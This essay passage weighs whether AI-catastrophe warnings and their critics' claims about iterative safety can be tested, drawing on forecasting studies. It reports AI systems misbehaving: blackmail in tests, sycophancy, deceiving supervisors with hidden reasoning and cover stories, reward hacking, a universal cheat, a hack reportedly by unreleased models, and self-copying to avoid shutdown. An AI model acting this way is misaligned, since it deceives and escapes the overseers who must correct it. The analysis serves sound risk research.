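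*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* disputes that a gradual change would give people enough time. It gives the example of 1940, when German troops came through the Ardennes forest one unit after another, but France couldn't use what it learned from the first units to rebuild its border defences before the rest arrived. It also describes Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the physics very well. The most likely cause was that fuel vapour had leaked slowly into the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness, and no test on Earth had reproduced that.

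The warning itself is falsifiable. If someone builds a superintelligence by current methods and people are still alive decades later, Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. But running this test means taking the risk they warn about, and nobody would be left to record the result if they were right. Barnett and colleagues' charge applies better to the theory behind the warning. If the argument about before and after makes good behaviour by today's models weak evidence against that theory, it usually makes bad behaviour weak evidence for it too.

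Suppose you give the theory a 50% chance, think it 80% likely that today's models will misbehave in some alarming way, and would raise your estimate to 60% if they did. You would then have to lower it to 10% if they didn't, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of alarming behaviour as support for their theory, including blackmail by Claude in tests and ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users. If these behaviours support the theory, then finding none of them would have been evidence against it.

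Cotra's theory does make an early prediction. She argued in 2022 that training would push a capable model to appear safe at all times while deceiving its supervisors whenever that earned more reward. The hidden reasoning and cover stories that Mills's sources describe look like the beginning of this. They support one step of her argument, but they don't show that such a model would seize power. The evidence also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had named reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a higher reward, among the most plausible risks. Evidence that models work together to gain lasting control when they think nobody can see them would distinguish the two views much better.

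### The critics' own conditional

Barnett and colleagues make a conditional claim of their own, roughly that people will be able to keep AI safe if developers keep releasing AI systems, finding problems and fixing them. Their main evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company fixed one problem after another.

This claim has the same weaknesses as the warnings. Barnett and colleagues' most direct statement is that iteration makes AI "safer", but a system can become safer every year and still not be safe enough. If a catastrophe happened, a defender could say that the claim didn't apply because the developers had been careless or hadn't really iterated. Barnett and colleagues also make an exception for AI that goes instantly from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity, but they don't say how quick the change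 would have to be to count.

Defenders of iteration can also explain away unfavourable evidence. If Mills's sources are right, the newest internal models are harder to control than earlier ones, reversing the trend up to GPT-5. Defenders can reply that the companies found the problem before release and are working on it, so iteration is working as intended. But if finding a problem and finding none both count as success, only a catastrophe could count against the claim.

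Iteration's record also looks better than it should, because its lessons all come from failures that people survived. Iteration works only while someone can still make repairs. According to *Irretrievability*, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update in November 1982 to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna towards Earth, and engineers never regained contact. An AI that resisted correction would deliberately prevent people from making repairs.

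Barnett and colleagues could make their claim testable by predicting what will happen with each new generation of models. For example, outside testers could give every generation the same secret set of tasks, adjusted to be equally hard for each, and measure the rate of serious violations. The critics would forecast that the rate will fall, and that developers will fix any serious new fault within six months without making the model better at hiding it. If the rate rose for two generations in a row, they would have to accept that iteration was failing. Their forecasts could be scored every year or so, far more often than a warning about extinction can be. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the difference between before and after a model is able to take over, these scores would still be little evidence about a model that can.

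### Looking for questions that resolve sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute, which did much of the work on reciprocal scoring, has looked for earlier events that ought to change people's minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for a structured debate that lasted weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The debate did not change either group's views much.

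The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would on average narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

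Part of the reason is that nobody can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction on average. Suppose the worried group starts at 20%, puts the chance of a Yes at 60%, and would move to 25% after a Yes and 12.5% after a No. Its average estimate afterwards is still 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 20%. The sceptics start at 0.12%, put the chance of a Yes at 20%, and would move to 0.4% after a Yes and 0.05% after a No, which also averages 0.12%. Because the groups disagree about the chance of a Yes, each should expect the other to move towards it. The sceptics should expect the worried group to fall to 15% on average, while the worried group should expect the sceptics to rise to only 0.26%. A Yes would widen the gap from about 20 points to more than 24.

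The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm could come, which a warning without a date does not show.

Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the same institute tried to find better questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and asked what could happen in the next few years that would greatly change their view of the risk, and then what could happen after that. The answers form a branching diagram that runs from near-term events to human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely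 some of these events were and how much each would change their estimate of the probability of human extinction.

By that measure, the tree questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The result is promising, but the sample was only eight people, and they were predicting their own changes of mind. People may revise their views less than they said they would, given that Tetlock's experts blamed the background conditions after a wrong forecast.

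The question about AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is a good one, but it is still hard to use. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for a 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cotra has since shared the results of an investigation by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, which found that the agents involved had developed a universal cheat. A worried forecaster would probably see this as a step towards a Yes. A sceptic could reasonably wait, because a model can break into a company's systems without being able to keep itself running against its owners' wishes.

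Some of the institute's other forecasts have now come due. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. In its follow-up report that year, the institute found little relation between how accurate people were on near-term questions and how worried they were about extinction. The Olympiad result counts against people who expected slow progress, including many of the sceptics, but it tests only whether AI would become very capable, not what the two groups said would happen if it did.
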